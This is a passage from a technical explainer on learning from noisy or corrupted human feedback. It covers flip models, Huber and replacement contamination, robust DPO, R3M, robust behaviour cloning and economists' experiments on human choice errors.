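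Including the flip model in the likelihood limits the damage from wrong labels. A vote that contradicts the learner's prediction then adds at most ln(1/f) to the loss, or 2.3 nats for f = 0.1, but the loss is no longer convex. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu et al., 2025) uses the squared difference between the predicted probability and the vote, which never exceeds 1, and its guarantees also cover cases where some labels are wrong in arbitrary ways.

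Flips also make data less informative. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the bound on their method's error grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2f), so the data needed for a given accuracy grow with the square of that factor. Compared with data without flips, the method needs 1.6 times as many comparisons at f = 0.1, 25 times as many at 0.4, and 100 times as many at 0.45. The proof assumes that the learner knows f, that the chatbot belongs to a simple class of models, and that the comparisons cover the relevant features well. Without good coverage, the bound on the chatbot's shortfall in performance shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. Zhou, Wu and Orabona later proved a square-root rate for the same kind of flips, which reduces the increase to four times.

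Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they flipped 40% of the 10,000 training comparisons at random. Robust DPO reached an average reward of 0.99, as high as ordinary DPO trained on clean labels. With the flipped labels, ordinary DPO fell to 0.88, and adding label smoothing lowered it further to 0.83. When they instead fitted a separate reward function and trained the model on it, the ordinary method scored 0.78, smoothing 0.87 and the corrected loss 0.94. The test favoured the corrected methods because the noise was exactly the kind that the correction assumes.

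Real annotations are harder because nobody knows f. On a public dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, the team tried flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and got the best accuracy with 0.1. With a larger model, Llama 2 7B, robust DPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for smoothing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.05 to 0.2 as a practical range for annotation noise. But the value of f that produces the best chatbot isn't necessarily the annotators' actual error rate, because it may partly make up for other faults in the error model.

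### Training on random labels

The bounds describe how much data a learner needs in theory. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how corrupted labels affect a reward model when nothing corrects for the corruption. In their dataset, annotators had rated each pair of answers on a seven-point scale, from much worse to much better. They replaced the ratings for a chosen share of the pairs with random draws from the seven levels. They then trained a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B and scored it on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two answers a higher reward. Guessing would score about 0.5.

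| Share of random labels | Average score | Ordinary chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.843 | 0.941 | 0.728 | 0.897 | 0.804 |
| 25% | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.678 | 0.885 | 0.722 |
| 50% | 0.757 | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.878 | 0.619 |
| 75% | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0.548 | 0.743 | 0.724 |
| 100% | 0.532 | 0.542 | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.668 |

The model still learned a good deal when three quarters of its labels were random, because a random label often points the right way. If an annotator correctly preferred A, a random label favours A three times in seven, favours B three times in seven, and is a tie one time in seven. At 75% corruption, about 57% of the labels therefore still favour A and 32% favour B. The random labels mostly cancel out, and the remaining quarter puts A ahead. Accuracy fell first on the harder comparisons, and on difficult chat it was already close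 to chance at 75%.

The individual scores are noisy. With entirely random labels, the model had nothing to learn from the annotators, yet it scored 0.668 on reasoning, higher than it did with half its labels intact. Small differences in the average may therefore be due to chance.

Afsharrad and colleagues also moved ratings by one level, up or down with equal probability. Even when they did this to every label, the average score was 0.846. They call this systematic noise, but shifts in both directions tend to cancel out. Simulating an annotator who always overrates the longer answer would test a different kind of error.

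### Slips in long demonstrations

Votes on separate pairs have no effect on each other, whereas a slip during a demonstration can change everything that follows. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a learner that watches an expert who sometimes slips, and wants to perform as well as the same expert would without the slips. At each step, the observed policy is

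π_η(a|s) = (1 − η) π\*(a|s) + η ν(a|s),

where π\* is the clean expert and ν is the distribution of slips. Epsilon-greedy choice is the case where π\* always takes the best action and ν is uniform. The learner estimates π\* directly, without a reward function.

Suppose first that the learner knows η and ν, and has only recordings to work from. It can look for the policy whose noisy version best explains them. For a deterministic expert and a finite list of |Π| candidate policies, Sriraman and colleagues prove that the learner comes within a distance d of the clean expert with roughly

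n = (1 − η)^−(H+2) × ln|Π| / d

recordings, up to a constant factor. H is the horizon, or number of steps, and d measures how much the two policies' sequences of situations and actions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. With η = 0.1, the leading factor is about 3.5 for 10 steps, 240 for 50 steps, 46,000 for 100 steps and 1.7 billion for 200. If the expert never slips, the factor is 1 at any length.

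The exponential arises because the learner sees a late step only in recordings with no earlier slip. Suppose someone building a house of cards slips on 10% of placements, and any slip makes the house collapse. Only about one recording in 34,000 has the 99 good placements needed to show how the person places the hundredth card. The proof that no other method can do much better uses the same idea. It considers two possible experts who behave identically until the last step, and also in the dead end that follows any earlier slip. In such cases, every method that relies on recordings alone needs an amount of data that grows at least as fast as (1 − η)^−(H+1).

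This is a worst case. A driver who misses a turn can usually find another route, and the rest of the trip still shows where they want to go. The exponential applies when an early slip hides what the expert would have done later.

### Asking about the learner's own situations

The learner can avoid the problem if it can build the house of cards itself and ask the expert at each step where they would put the next card. The expert still gives a random answer 10% of the time, but a bad answer doesn't knock anything over. The learner can carry on with its own placement and ask again at the next card, so each mistake spoils only one answer.

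Sriraman and colleagues turn this into an algorithm called NAIL, which keeps a weight for each candidate policy. In every round it acts according to the weighted mixture, queries the noisy expert about each situation it reached, and raises the weights of the candidates whose noisy versions make the answers most probable. The number of rounds needed grows with H²/(1 − η)², so doubling the steps from 100 to 200 quadruples it. With recordings and η = 0.1, the same change multiplies the requirement by about 38,000.

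Each round involves H questions, which is a lot to ask of a person when H is large. The guarantee also assumes that the expert makes mistakes at the same rate in situations the learner's own actions led to. But someone skilled at building card towers may not know what to do with a beginner's lopsided one.

So far the learner has known η and ν, which is unrealistic when the expert is a person. If it knows neither, it may be unable to tell intended actions from slips. Suppose an expert goes left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time in the same situation. The expert may mean to go left and go right by mistake 40% of the time, or mean to go right and go left by mistake 60% of the time. To rule out cases like this, Sriraman and colleagues assume that the expert always intends the same action in a given situation, that a slip lands on any particular action with probability at most ρ, and that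 η is at most some α with α(1 + ρ) < 1. The intended action is then always the most common one.

If slips can all land on the same wrong action, ρ is 1 and η has to stay below one half. If they spread evenly over 50 actions, ρ is 0.02 and η can be as high as 98%, because each wrong action still comes up less often than the right one. Under these assumptions, a second algorithm learns the expert's policy without knowing η or ν, in a number of rounds that doesn't depend on H. The assumptions exclude an expert who makes the same mistake most of the time.

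### Two tests with language models as experts

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on language models, using a practical version of NAIL that trains by gradient descent. In the first task, a small model learned to add 31 numbers modulo 7 (keeping only the remainder after division by 7) and to write down the running total after each number. The expert was a trained model that made almost no errors, and the researchers replaced 20% of its tokens with random digits. After the first wrong total, they randomized all its later output. Only about 0.3% of the recorded solutions were entirely correct.

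Cloning the recordings failed completely, while both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. Standard on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own solutions and a teacher model scores them, also failed. That student samples its tokens at random, so it often makes an early error, after which the noisy teacher gives no useful feedback. NAIL's student always writes its most probable token, so it goes longer before making an error. Without the noise, cloning learned fastest. The researchers designed the noise to be pessimistic, and cloning did much better with shorter sums and lower noise rates. In some cases a little noise helped cloning, perhaps by showing the model situations it would not otherwise have seen.

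The other task was GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. The teacher was Gemma 3 1B, which solved 60% of the problems at its normal sampling temperature, and the student was a smaller version that started at 9%. To make the teacher noisy, the researchers raised its temperature from 1 to 4, which reduced the teacher's accuracy to zero. With the normal teacher, every method that let the student ask for feedback beat cloning, and the best reached about 40%. With the noisy teacher, cloning left the student worse than it started, and standard distillation ended at zero. The researchers report in the main text that only one version of NAIL still learned something, and in an appendix that both finished above the student's initial 9%.

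This second test doesn't use a fixed error rate. Temperature is 1/β in the Boltzmann formula, so raising it from 1 to 4 cuts β to a quarter, and the teacher's less plausible tokens remain rarer than its more plausible ones. The result suggests that asking for feedback on the learner's own work can help with other kinds of random noise, although the guarantees don't cover this case.

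## Contamination, in which a fraction of the data can be anything

A contamination model specifies how much of the data can be bad but, unlike Boltzmann rationality and fixed error rates, not which mistakes people are likely to make. In Huber's 1964 model, the data come from the mixture (1 − ε)P + εQ. The learner has an upper limit on ε and a form for P, such as a Boltzmann choice with an unknown reward gap, but has no information about Q.

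### Adding bad votes and rewriting good ones

It helps to imagine an adversary who picks the bad data to mislead the learner, because an estimate that stays accurate under the worst possible Q also stays accurate under every milder one. In Huber's model, the adversary can add bad data but cannot remove good data, because chance decides which observations are bad, regardless of what a careful voter would have answered. In the replacement model, the adversary reads the whole clean sample and then replaces whichever fraction ε of the observations they choose.

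Suppose 75% of careful voters prefer answer A to answer B, and an adversary with ε = 0.1 wants B to look better. Under Huber's model, about 90 of every 100 votes come from careful voters and the other 10 all go to B, so A's share falls to 67.5% (75% of 90). The replacement adversary lowers it further, to 65%, because it starts with 100 careful votes and changes 10 of the 75 for A into votes for B.

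Huber's model fits fake accounts that add reviews to a website. The replacement model fits a hacked database and some ordinary human errors. If annotators err mainly when an answer contains a subtle falsehood, the correct votes that would have exposed those answers are missing, and Huber's model doesn't allow for missing votes.

Authors don't always distinguish the terms "Huber contamination" and "replacement". In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026) call their model Huber contamination, but it is a replacement model because an attacker can inspect the data and rewrite up to a fraction ε of it.

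### How far bad data can move an estimate

Suppose 100 people say how many seconds they would wait for a better answer, and most say about 10. If one of them types 10 million, the mean rises to about 100,000 seconds, while the median stays at about 10.

The breakdown point of an estimate is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push it arbitrarily far. The mean of 100 answers has a breakdown point of 1%, and this falls towards zero as the sample grows. The median has a breakdown point of one half, because the middle answer stays within the range of the good answers as long as they are in the majority.

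Bad data can shift the median even when there is too little of it to make the median break down. Suppose the clean data follow a standard normal distribution, and let Φ(x) be the share of it below x. Huber's adversary does the most damage by putting all the bad data far to one side, which moves the median to the point where (1 − ε)Φ(x) = 1/2. If 10% of the data is bad (ε = 0.1), then Φ(x) = 0.556 and x = 0.14. The replacement adversary takes the lowest 10% of the data and moves it to the far right, so the median moves to the point where Φ(x) − ε = 1/2, which gives x = 0.25.

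| ε | Largest shift of the median, Huber | Largest shift, replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 0.4 | 0.97 | 1.28 |

If any fraction ε of the data above zero is contaminated, the mean can be moved arbitrarily far. The median resists contamination better, but it is less precise on clean normal data, where it needs about 57% more observations to match the mean.

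A vote can't take an arbitrarily extreme value, because it can only be for A or for B. Although the vote share is a mean, contamination can therefore move it by at most ε. But contamination can still have an unlimited effect on the reward gap that the learner calculates from the share, because the gap grows without limit as the share approaches 100%.

### What a 70–30 vote can still reveal

Suppose 70% of the recorded votes favour A and ε = 0.1. Let p be the share of clean votes for A, and b the share of contaminated votes for A. Under Huber's model,

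0.7 = 0.9p + 0.1b, so p = (0.7 − 0.1b) / 0.9.

The learner knows only that b is between 0 and 1. The clean share is 66.7% if all the bad votes went to A and 77.8% if they all went to B, so with β = 1 the reward gap is between 0.69 and 1.25. Under replacement, the adversary may have changed 10 votes in 100 in either direction, so the clean share is between 60% and 80% and the gap is between 0.41 and 1.39.

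The same calculation gives very different results for other vote shares.

| Recorded share for A | Clean share, Huber | Reward gap | Clean share, replacement | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 46–57% | −0.18 to 0.27 | 41–61% | −0.36 to 0.45 |
| 70% | 67–78% | 0.69 to 1.25 | 60–80% | 0.41 to 1.39 |
| 90% | 89–100% | 2.08 to no limit | 80–100% | 1.39 to no limit |
| 99% | 99–100% | 4.49 to no limit | 89–100% | 2.09 to no limit |

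At 51%, the learner can't determine which answer is better. At 99%, it can conclude that A is much better but can't put an upper limit on the gap. In the earlier example of misclicks on a dangerous answer, the Huber interval contains the true gap of 10, but also 5 and 500.

More data reduce the sampling error added to these intervals but don't narrow the intervals themselves. With sampling error included, the Huber interval for the clean share is about 57–88% with 100 votes and about 66–79% with 10,000. With unlimited votes it is still 66.7–77.8%. A better method can't narrow it either, because a clean share of 66.7% with every bad vote for A produces the same data as a clean share of 77.8% with every bad vote for B.

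A learner that must give one number can limit its error by choosing the middle of the interval, which is off by at most 5.6 percentage points under Huber's model and 10 under replacement. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves similar limits for programs that learn to sort examples into two classes from data whose labels were all correct before contamination. The best achievable error rate is ½ε/(1 − ε) if the adversary can only add examples, and 1.5ε if it can rewrite them. At ε = 0.1, these rates are 5.6% and 15%. The second falls to 10% if the learner also has reliable information about which examples are common. These error rates apply to learners that can randomise their answers.

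Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions narrow a quantity to a range but don't determine its value. In 1995 Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski derived the ranges for bad data in general. They distinguished "contaminated" data, where errors are independent of the true answer, from "corrupted" data, where errors may depend on it. For a yes-or-no answer, their ranges for contaminated and corrupted data are the Huber and replacement intervals above, respectively.

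A range can be enough for a decision. If 70% of recorded votes favor A over B, then A is better for any ε below 0.4 under Huber's model, or below 0.2 under replacement. Several ranges together can also test the Boltzmann model. In the earlier example, votes of 70% for A over B and 90% for B over C implied 95% for A over C. If up to 10% of the votes on each pair are contaminated, a recorded share for A over C as low as 85% is still consistent with the Boltzmann model under Huber contamination, and as low as 76% under replacement.

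Those figures depend on the limit applying to each pair separately. A limit of 10% on the whole dataset is much weaker, because a replacement adversary can choose which votes to change. Turning a 30–70 vote into a 70–30 vote takes 40 changes in every 100 votes. If every pair had a 30–70 split, an adversary rewriting 10% of all votes could reverse a quarter of the pairs.

### Robust behaviour cloning

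Demonstrations give the learner more information than repeated votes on one pair, because a policy that fits most of the recorded actions can reveal that others are out of place. Ordinary behaviour cloning uses this information poorly because it minimises the average of −ln π(a|s), the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, and a few extreme values can dominate an average. An action to which the policy gives a probability of one in a million adds as much to the total as nearly 1,400 actions with a probability of 99%.

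In the setting Liu and colleagues study, an adversary can rewrite any fraction ε of the recorded situation–action pairs. Their method replaces the average with a median of batch averages.

1. It divides the data at random into batches of at most 1/(3ε) pairs.
2. For a candidate policy π and a rival policy π′, it calculates the average loss of each on every batch, ℓ_j(π) and ℓ_j(π′).
3. It takes the median over all batches of the difference ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′).
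4. It looks for the policy π whose largest median difference, against any rival, is as small as possible.

The complete objective is

min over π, max over π′, of median_j [ℓ_j(π) − ℓ_j(π′)].

The batch size ensures that most batches are clean. With 60,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, there are 6,000 bad pairs and 20,000 batches of three. Even if every bad pair lands in a different batch, 14,000 batches contain no bad data. The adversary can make the other 6,000 differences as extreme as it likes, but the median still falls between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the clean batches.

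The rival policy helps find the expert. If π is far from what the expert does, a rival that copies the expert will fit the typical batch better, so the median difference will be large. If π matches the expert, no rival can do much better on most batches. Liu and colleagues note that minimising the median loss without a rival can also work in practice, but they chose the min-max version because it is easier to analyse.

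Neural networks make this objective non-convex, so the practical algorithm only approximates it. At each step, it divides the data into new random batches and finds the batch with the median difference. It then updates π to reduce the difference on that batch and π′ to increase it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four simulated robots, including Hopper, which has to hop forwards on one leg. The expert was a trained program. They replaced up to 20% of its recorded actions, chosen at random, with either extreme or uniformly random values. On Hopper, ordinary cloning got much worse as the corruption increased, while the robust method performed almost as well at 20% as ordinary cloning did on clean data. In another test, they kept the corruption at 15% and varied the sample from 5,000 to 80,000 pairs. Ordinary cloning still did poorly with more data, whereas the robust method stayed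 close to the results for clean data.

This is good evidence of robustness to scattered corruption, but weaker evidence of robustness to a clever adversary, because the bad actions went in no consistent direction. The corruption also changed only the record, so it never put the robot in a situation the expert would have avoided, as a real slip can.

### The part of the error that stays

Liu and colleagues say that their method achieves robustness "at no cost of statistical estimation error". Their theorem bounds the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert's, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, by a constant times

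ln(|Π|/δ) / N + τ.

Here |Π| is the number of candidate policies, δ the allowed probability of failure, N the number of recorded pairs, and τ the final value of the min-max objective. The first term is the same as for ordinary cloning on clean data and shrinks as N grows, so the claim is correct for that term. But τ includes any error from failing to solve the optimisation problem, plus a part of order ε that doesn't shrink with more data.

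Some lasting error is unavoidable, for the same reason that the vote interval doesn't shrink to a point. But the bound allows more than this minimum, because it limits the squared distance to order ε. The distance can therefore be of order √ε, or about 0.32 at ε = 0.1, ignoring constants.

The guarantee for the robot's performance is even weaker, because it multiplies the distance by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on future rewards. With γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000, but the total discounted reward can't exceed 100 times the largest reward for a single step. Unless the hidden constant is very small, the bound at ε = 0.1 is larger than the worst possible loss. The results on Hopper are therefore much better than the theorem guarantees.

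The learner must know an upper limit on ε to choose the batch size. At ε = 0.2, the rule allows one pair per batch, so the method takes a median over single observations. When ε is above one third, the rule requires batches smaller than one pair, even though the theorem is stated for any ε below one half.

### Capping the pull of each vote

For comparisons, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give each vote its own correction term. Their method, R3M, models the probability of recorded vote i as

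1 / (1 + exp(−[r(winner) − r(loser) + δ_i])),

where δ_i is zero for an ordinary vote. A large positive δ_i lets the learner accept a vote for the worse answer without changing its rewards. To prevent it from explaining away every inconvenient vote, the method adds a penalty of λ|δ_i| to the loss. It works best when few votes need correcting, which is why Bukharin and colleagues call the corruption sparse.

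For fixed rewards, the best correction has a simple form:

δ_i = max{0, ln(1/λ − 1) − [r(winner) − r(loser)]}.

With λ = 0.5, the logarithm is zero, so votes that agree with the current rewards get no correction. A vote that contradicts a reward gap of 3 gets a correction of 3, and the model then gives that vote a probability of 0.5. Training alternates between updating the corrections and updating the rewards, which adds almost no computation.

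Substituting this formula back into the loss shows that the corrections in R3M limit each vote's pull on the reward gap to at most λ. In ordinary reward modelling with β = 1, that pull can approach 1. Huber proposed the same idea for averages in 1964. In his method, observations near the centre pull in proportion to their distance from it, and those beyond a threshold all pull equally.

The cap also affects honest disagreement. Suppose 100 people vote 70–30 for A over B, nobody cheats, and λ = 0.5. The cap limits the 30 votes for B to a combined pull of 15, which the 70 votes for A balance at an estimated gap of 1.30. The Boltzmann estimate, which is correct here, is 0.85. R3M overestimates how much better A is because it treats some of the ordinary noise as corruption. With λ at 0.7 or above, the cap has no effect on this vote and R3M also gives 0.85.

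Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error in the rewards is at most a constant times

(4s + C₀m) / n,

where n is the number of comparisons, s the number of corrupted ones, m the number of situation–action pairs, and C₀ another constant. The error vanishes only if s grows more slowly than n. If a fixed fraction ε of votes is corrupted, 4s/n stays at 4ε. The leading constant also grows exponentially with the size of the rewards and corruptions. It is about 90,000 when their combined limit in the proof is 5.

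The theorem sets the penalty λ to 1 in the units used here. At that value, increasing δ_i always adds more to the penalty than to the likelihood, so every estimated correction is zero and R3M becomes ordinary reward modelling. The theorem therefore shows that the ordinary method tolerates a small number of bounded corruptions, and evidence that the corrections help has to come from experiments.

Bukharin and colleagues trained three simulated robots on artificial votes with three kinds of error, each at three levels. R3M did better than ordinary reward modelling in 26 of the 27 combinations, including those in which a short-sighted judge gave too much weight to recent events. The hardest test reversed the votes on the pairs with the largest reward gaps, where the Boltzmann model makes errors least likely. In the next table, a score of 1 means the result was as good as training on the true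 reward.

| Share of votes reversed | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% | Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.19 |
| 6.25% | R3M | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 12.5% | R3M | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.19 |
| 25% | Ordinary | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| 25% | R3M | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

R3M usually helped, but neither method performed well when a quarter of the votes were wrong in the places where errors do the most damage. Many of the differences were also smaller than the variation between training runs.

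Bukharin and colleagues then added the corrections to DPO and trained Llama 2 7B on two public datasets of human votes. A language model compared the trained models' outputs with the starting model's. On dialogue, the win rate was 64.1% with the corrections and 59.9% without. On summaries, the rates were 62.1% and 57.7%. Filtering out suspicious votes and training again did about as well on summaries (62.6%) but took twice the computation. R3M gave non-zero corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue votes and 10.8% of the summary votes. These two percentages depend on λ, which the researchers tuned, so they aren't estimates of ε.

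### Corruption alongside other faults

Corrupted votes are only one reason a chatbot can learn the wrong thing. Training can also push it towards unusual answers whose fitted reward is too high, which researchers call overoptimisation, or towards long answers. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines R3M's corrections with a term that discourages answers unlike those in the data and a small penalty for each token. It also fixes a mistake in R3M's formula, under which the probabilities of the two possible votes don't add to 1. The fix doesn't change the fitted loss, because the learner can choose the sign of each correction.

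Their bound on the chatbot's shortfall is proportional to

√[(total corruption + a term that grows with ln N) / N],

where the total adds up the sizes of all the true corruptions. To match the rate for clean data, this total can grow only as fast as ln N. When the dataset grows from 10,000 votes to a million, the total can rise by only half. If a fixed fraction of votes is corrupted instead, the total grows with N and the bound levels off at a value proportional to √ε.

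This theorem also rules out any corrections, because it requires λ to be at least 1/(1 + e^(−R)), where R is the largest possible reward gap. With λ that large, a correction would require a vote that contradicts a gap larger than R, and no gap is that large. The theorem also sets the strength of the term against overoptimisation using the true total corruption, which would be unknown in practice.

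Chen and colleagues tried each part separately on a public dataset of about 7,000 comparisons. The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 was 6.3% for ordinary DPO, 7.0% with the corrections, 7.3% with the length penalty, and 7.6% with all three parts. The gain from the corrections is small, and nobody knows how many votes in the dataset were wrong.

### Discarding the votes that fit worst

Mandal and colleagues use a more direct method, trimmed maximum likelihood. The learner looks for the rewards and the subset of (1 − ε)N comparisons that together give the highest likelihood. It starts with a guess at the rewards, keeps the comparisons that the guess explains best, refits the rewards to them, and repeats until the likelihood stops improving much. Their adversary can alter the recorded behaviour as well as the votes, so the learner first filters out comparisons with suspicious features.

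On a single 70–30 vote with ε = 0.1, trimming removes ten votes for B, because the remaining 70–20 split has a higher likelihood. A's share of the remaining votes is then 77.8% and the gap is 1.25, the upper end of the Huber interval. Like R3M, trimming resolves the ambiguity in favour of the majority. It makes more sense when many different comparisons depend on the same few reward weights, since a false vote may then conflict with hundreds of others.

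After fitting the rewards, the learner keeps every reward function that explains the data nearly as well as the fitted one and chooses a policy that performs well under the least favourable of them. How much contamination can hurt this policy depends on what the data cover. If the comparisons vary in every direction that matters to the reward, the bound on the policy's shortfall is almost proportional to ε. Under two weaker conditions, it is proportional to √ε or ε^(1/4). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.001 cuts the bound about 100-fold in the best case, 10-fold with √ε, and about threefold with ε^(1/4). All three bounds assume enough data to make sampling error negligible. The algorithm needs ε as an input, and its authors tested it only in preliminary grid-world simulations.

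Zhou and colleagues, in their unified analysis of RLHF and DPO, improve the worst of these rates from ε^(1/4) to √ε for an adversary who can rewrite votes but not answers. They also found that an earlier version of Mandal and colleagues' proof had wrongly left out a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. Their own bound includes that factor. They also show that the error of robust DPO, which corrects for random flips, no longer vanishes when an adversary chooses which votes to change.

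### Privacy noise before or after corruption

Zhou and colleagues also study what happens when a privacy device flips votes at a known rate f and an adversary rewrites some of them. The adversary can do more damage after the device flips the votes than before. To undo the flips, the learner divides by 1 − 2f, which at f = 0.4 multiplies any remaining error by five. If the adversary rewrites 10% of the votes before the flips, the estimated share can be off by 10 percentage points. If the adversary acts afterwards, the correction can magnify the error to 50 points. Stronger privacy requires flipping more votes, which increases this multiplier and makes later tampering more effective.

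Square χPO, the method with a bounded squared loss, has a guarantee for Huber contamination of votes. Zhou and colleagues assume that each vote independently comes from an arbitrary source with probability ε, so the adversary can't concentrate the bad votes on a few pairs. The guarantee keeps a term of order √ε even with unlimited data, but it covers far more general models than linear rewards. On a single 70–30 vote, the squared loss gives a share of 70%, as ordinary fitting does.

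### A fixed number of flips

Contamination is easier to overcome if the adversary can reverse a fixed number of comparisons rather than a fixed fraction of them. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives one comparison of its behaviour with a fixed reference after each of K rounds. The adversary sees each honest comparison and can reverse at most C of them in total.

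A false vote does the most damage when it concerns something the learner knows little about. The algorithm therefore gives less weight to comparisons whose features have rarely appeared in the data, and it sets each weight before receiving the vote. It also widens its range of plausible rewards to allow for C false votes.

The total shortfall over all rounds has a part that grows with √K and a part proportional to C. If C is fixed at 100, the average shortfall per round approaches zero as K grows. If C is 1% of K, the average levels off, as it does under ordinary contamination.

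Ni and Lai's learner is designed to improve its worst results, such as the average over the worst 10% of outcomes. False votes matter more for this goal than for average performance, because an adversary can concentrate them on those outcomes. Moving from the overall average to the worst 10% multiplies the corruption part of the bound by 10 and the clean part by only about 3. In simulations with four kinds of attack, the method had a lower total shortfall with weights than without them.

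### What the clean part must look like

Each guarantee needs a limit on the bad data and an assumption about the rest.

| Work | Bad data allowed | Assumption about the clean data | Who supplies the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Any fraction ε of recorded actions and situations | A near-optimal expert whose policy is among the candidates | The user, who needs ε for the batch size |
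| Bukharin and colleagues | A few votes, each shifted by a bounded amount | Boltzmann votes | Nobody directly; the user tunes λ |
| Chen and colleagues | Shifts with a small total size | Boltzmann votes with bounded rewards | The theorem uses the true total |
| Mandal and colleagues | Any fraction ε of votes and recorded behaviour | Boltzmann votes, with linear rewards and dynamics | The user, who has to supply ε |
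| Zhou and colleagues, unified analysis | Any fraction ε of votes | Boltzmann votes with linear rewards, or an equivalent form for DPO | The user for pessimistic RLHF; the DPO version doesn't need ε |
| Zhou and colleagues, Square χPO | Each vote with probability ε | Boltzmann votes in the main result | Not an input, but the theorem needs a well-chosen regularisation strength |
| Ni and Lai | At most C flips | Votes that follow a known function of the reward gap, with linear rewards | The user, who has to supply C |

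Votes on several pairs together can show that an assumed ε is too small, but they can't show that it is too large, because data that fit with ε = 0.2 also fit with ε = 0.3. An upper limit on ε has to come from another source, such as an audit in which experts check a random sample of votes.

Every row also assumes that the clean data follow a model the learner already has. Zhou and colleagues loosen this assumption the most, in an extension of Square χPO that doesn't require a reward function. The extension allows clean preferences to be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, but the true vote probabilities still have to be among those the learner considers.

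Suppose all voters are honest and careful, but they don't follow the Boltzmann model. Seventy per cent prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 75% prefer A to C. No reward function fits all three results under that model unless the learner allows for Huber contamination of about 19% on each pair. At that level (ε = 0.19), the learner infers that about 92% of clean votes favour A over C and wrongly attributes the difference from the recorded 75% to bad votes.

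## What human errors look like when they are measured

Economists tested models of random error on people long before anyone trained a chatbot on human votes. In a typical experiment, someone chooses between two lotteries, such as £30 for certain and an 80% chance of £45, knowing that the experimenter will play out one of their choices for real money. Each person answers dozens of these questions, often repeating some, so the experimenter can measure how much their choices vary.

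### Constant errors against white noise

Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared two explanations of this variation. In the constant-probability model, or tremble, people err at a fixed rate. In the white-noise model, they misjudge the difference in value by a normally distributed amount, which gives almost the same curve as the Boltzmann model.

The data came from an earlier experiment in which 80 people answered 100 questions twice, several days apart. The second time, the questions came in a new order, with left and right swapped. Carbone and Hey combined each error model with nine theories of how people value lotteries. They fitted all 18 combinations to each person's answers separately and ranked them by fit, with a penalty for extra parameters.

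Neither error model was best for everyone. Carbone and Hey print the full rankings for four people. For two of them, all nine constant-probability combinations ranked above all nine white-noise ones, while for another, white-noise combinations took eight of the top nine places. Across the 80 people, rankings this lopsided were much more common than chance would produce.

The constant-probability model did better overall, but the comparison was slightly uneven. People could answer that they were indifferent between the lotteries. The constant-probability model grouped that answer with choosing the other lottery and counted both as a mistake, whereas the white-noise model had the harder task of predicting each separately. On the other hand, the search method for the constant-probability model could miss the best fit. The overall lead is therefore weak evidence that people in general make errors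 at a fixed rate.

### An error in one theory is a preference in another

Carbone and Hey needed theories of value because nobody can count a person's errors without assuming what the person prefers. Suppose someone takes the certain £30 over the gamble, which pays £36 on average. If people maximise their average winnings, this choice is an error across a gap of £6. But if the value of money is its square root, the certain sum is worth 5.48 and the gamble 5.37, so the choice is correct and the options are close in value. Changing the theory therefore changes both the number of errors and their apparent relation to the reward gap, so any test of an error model on such data also tests the assumed theory of preference.

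Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012), in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, point out that whether a pattern of choices counts as a systematic violation of a theory depends on the noise the researcher assumes. For example, suppose people choose first between a certain £30 and an 80% chance of £45, and then between a 25% chance of £30 and a 20% chance of £45. The second choice divides both chances of winning by four. Under expected utility theory, the standard economic account, this also divides the gap in expected utility by four, so the preferred option stays the same. If people who took the certain £30 often switch to the riskier option in the second choice, and few switch the other way, this looks like a bias.

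Random errors can produce the same asymmetry. Suppose everyone prefers the safer option in both questions, and Boltzmann errors mean that 80% choose it in the original question. If the gap in value between the options is a quarter as large in the new question, 59% choose the safer option there. About 33% of people then switch from safe to risky and only 12% from risky to safe, although nobody's preference has changed. But Boltzmann noise can't make a person who prefers the safer option choose the riskier one more than half the time.

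Repeating a question partly avoids the problem. If someone with a strict and fixed preference gives different answers on two days, at least one answer is wrong, whatever the preference is. With a constant error rate e, the answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e) on every question, whereas under white noise they differ more often when the options are close in value. Repetition doesn't reveal a mistake that someone makes on both days, because the answers match.

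### Preferences that vary from one moment to the next

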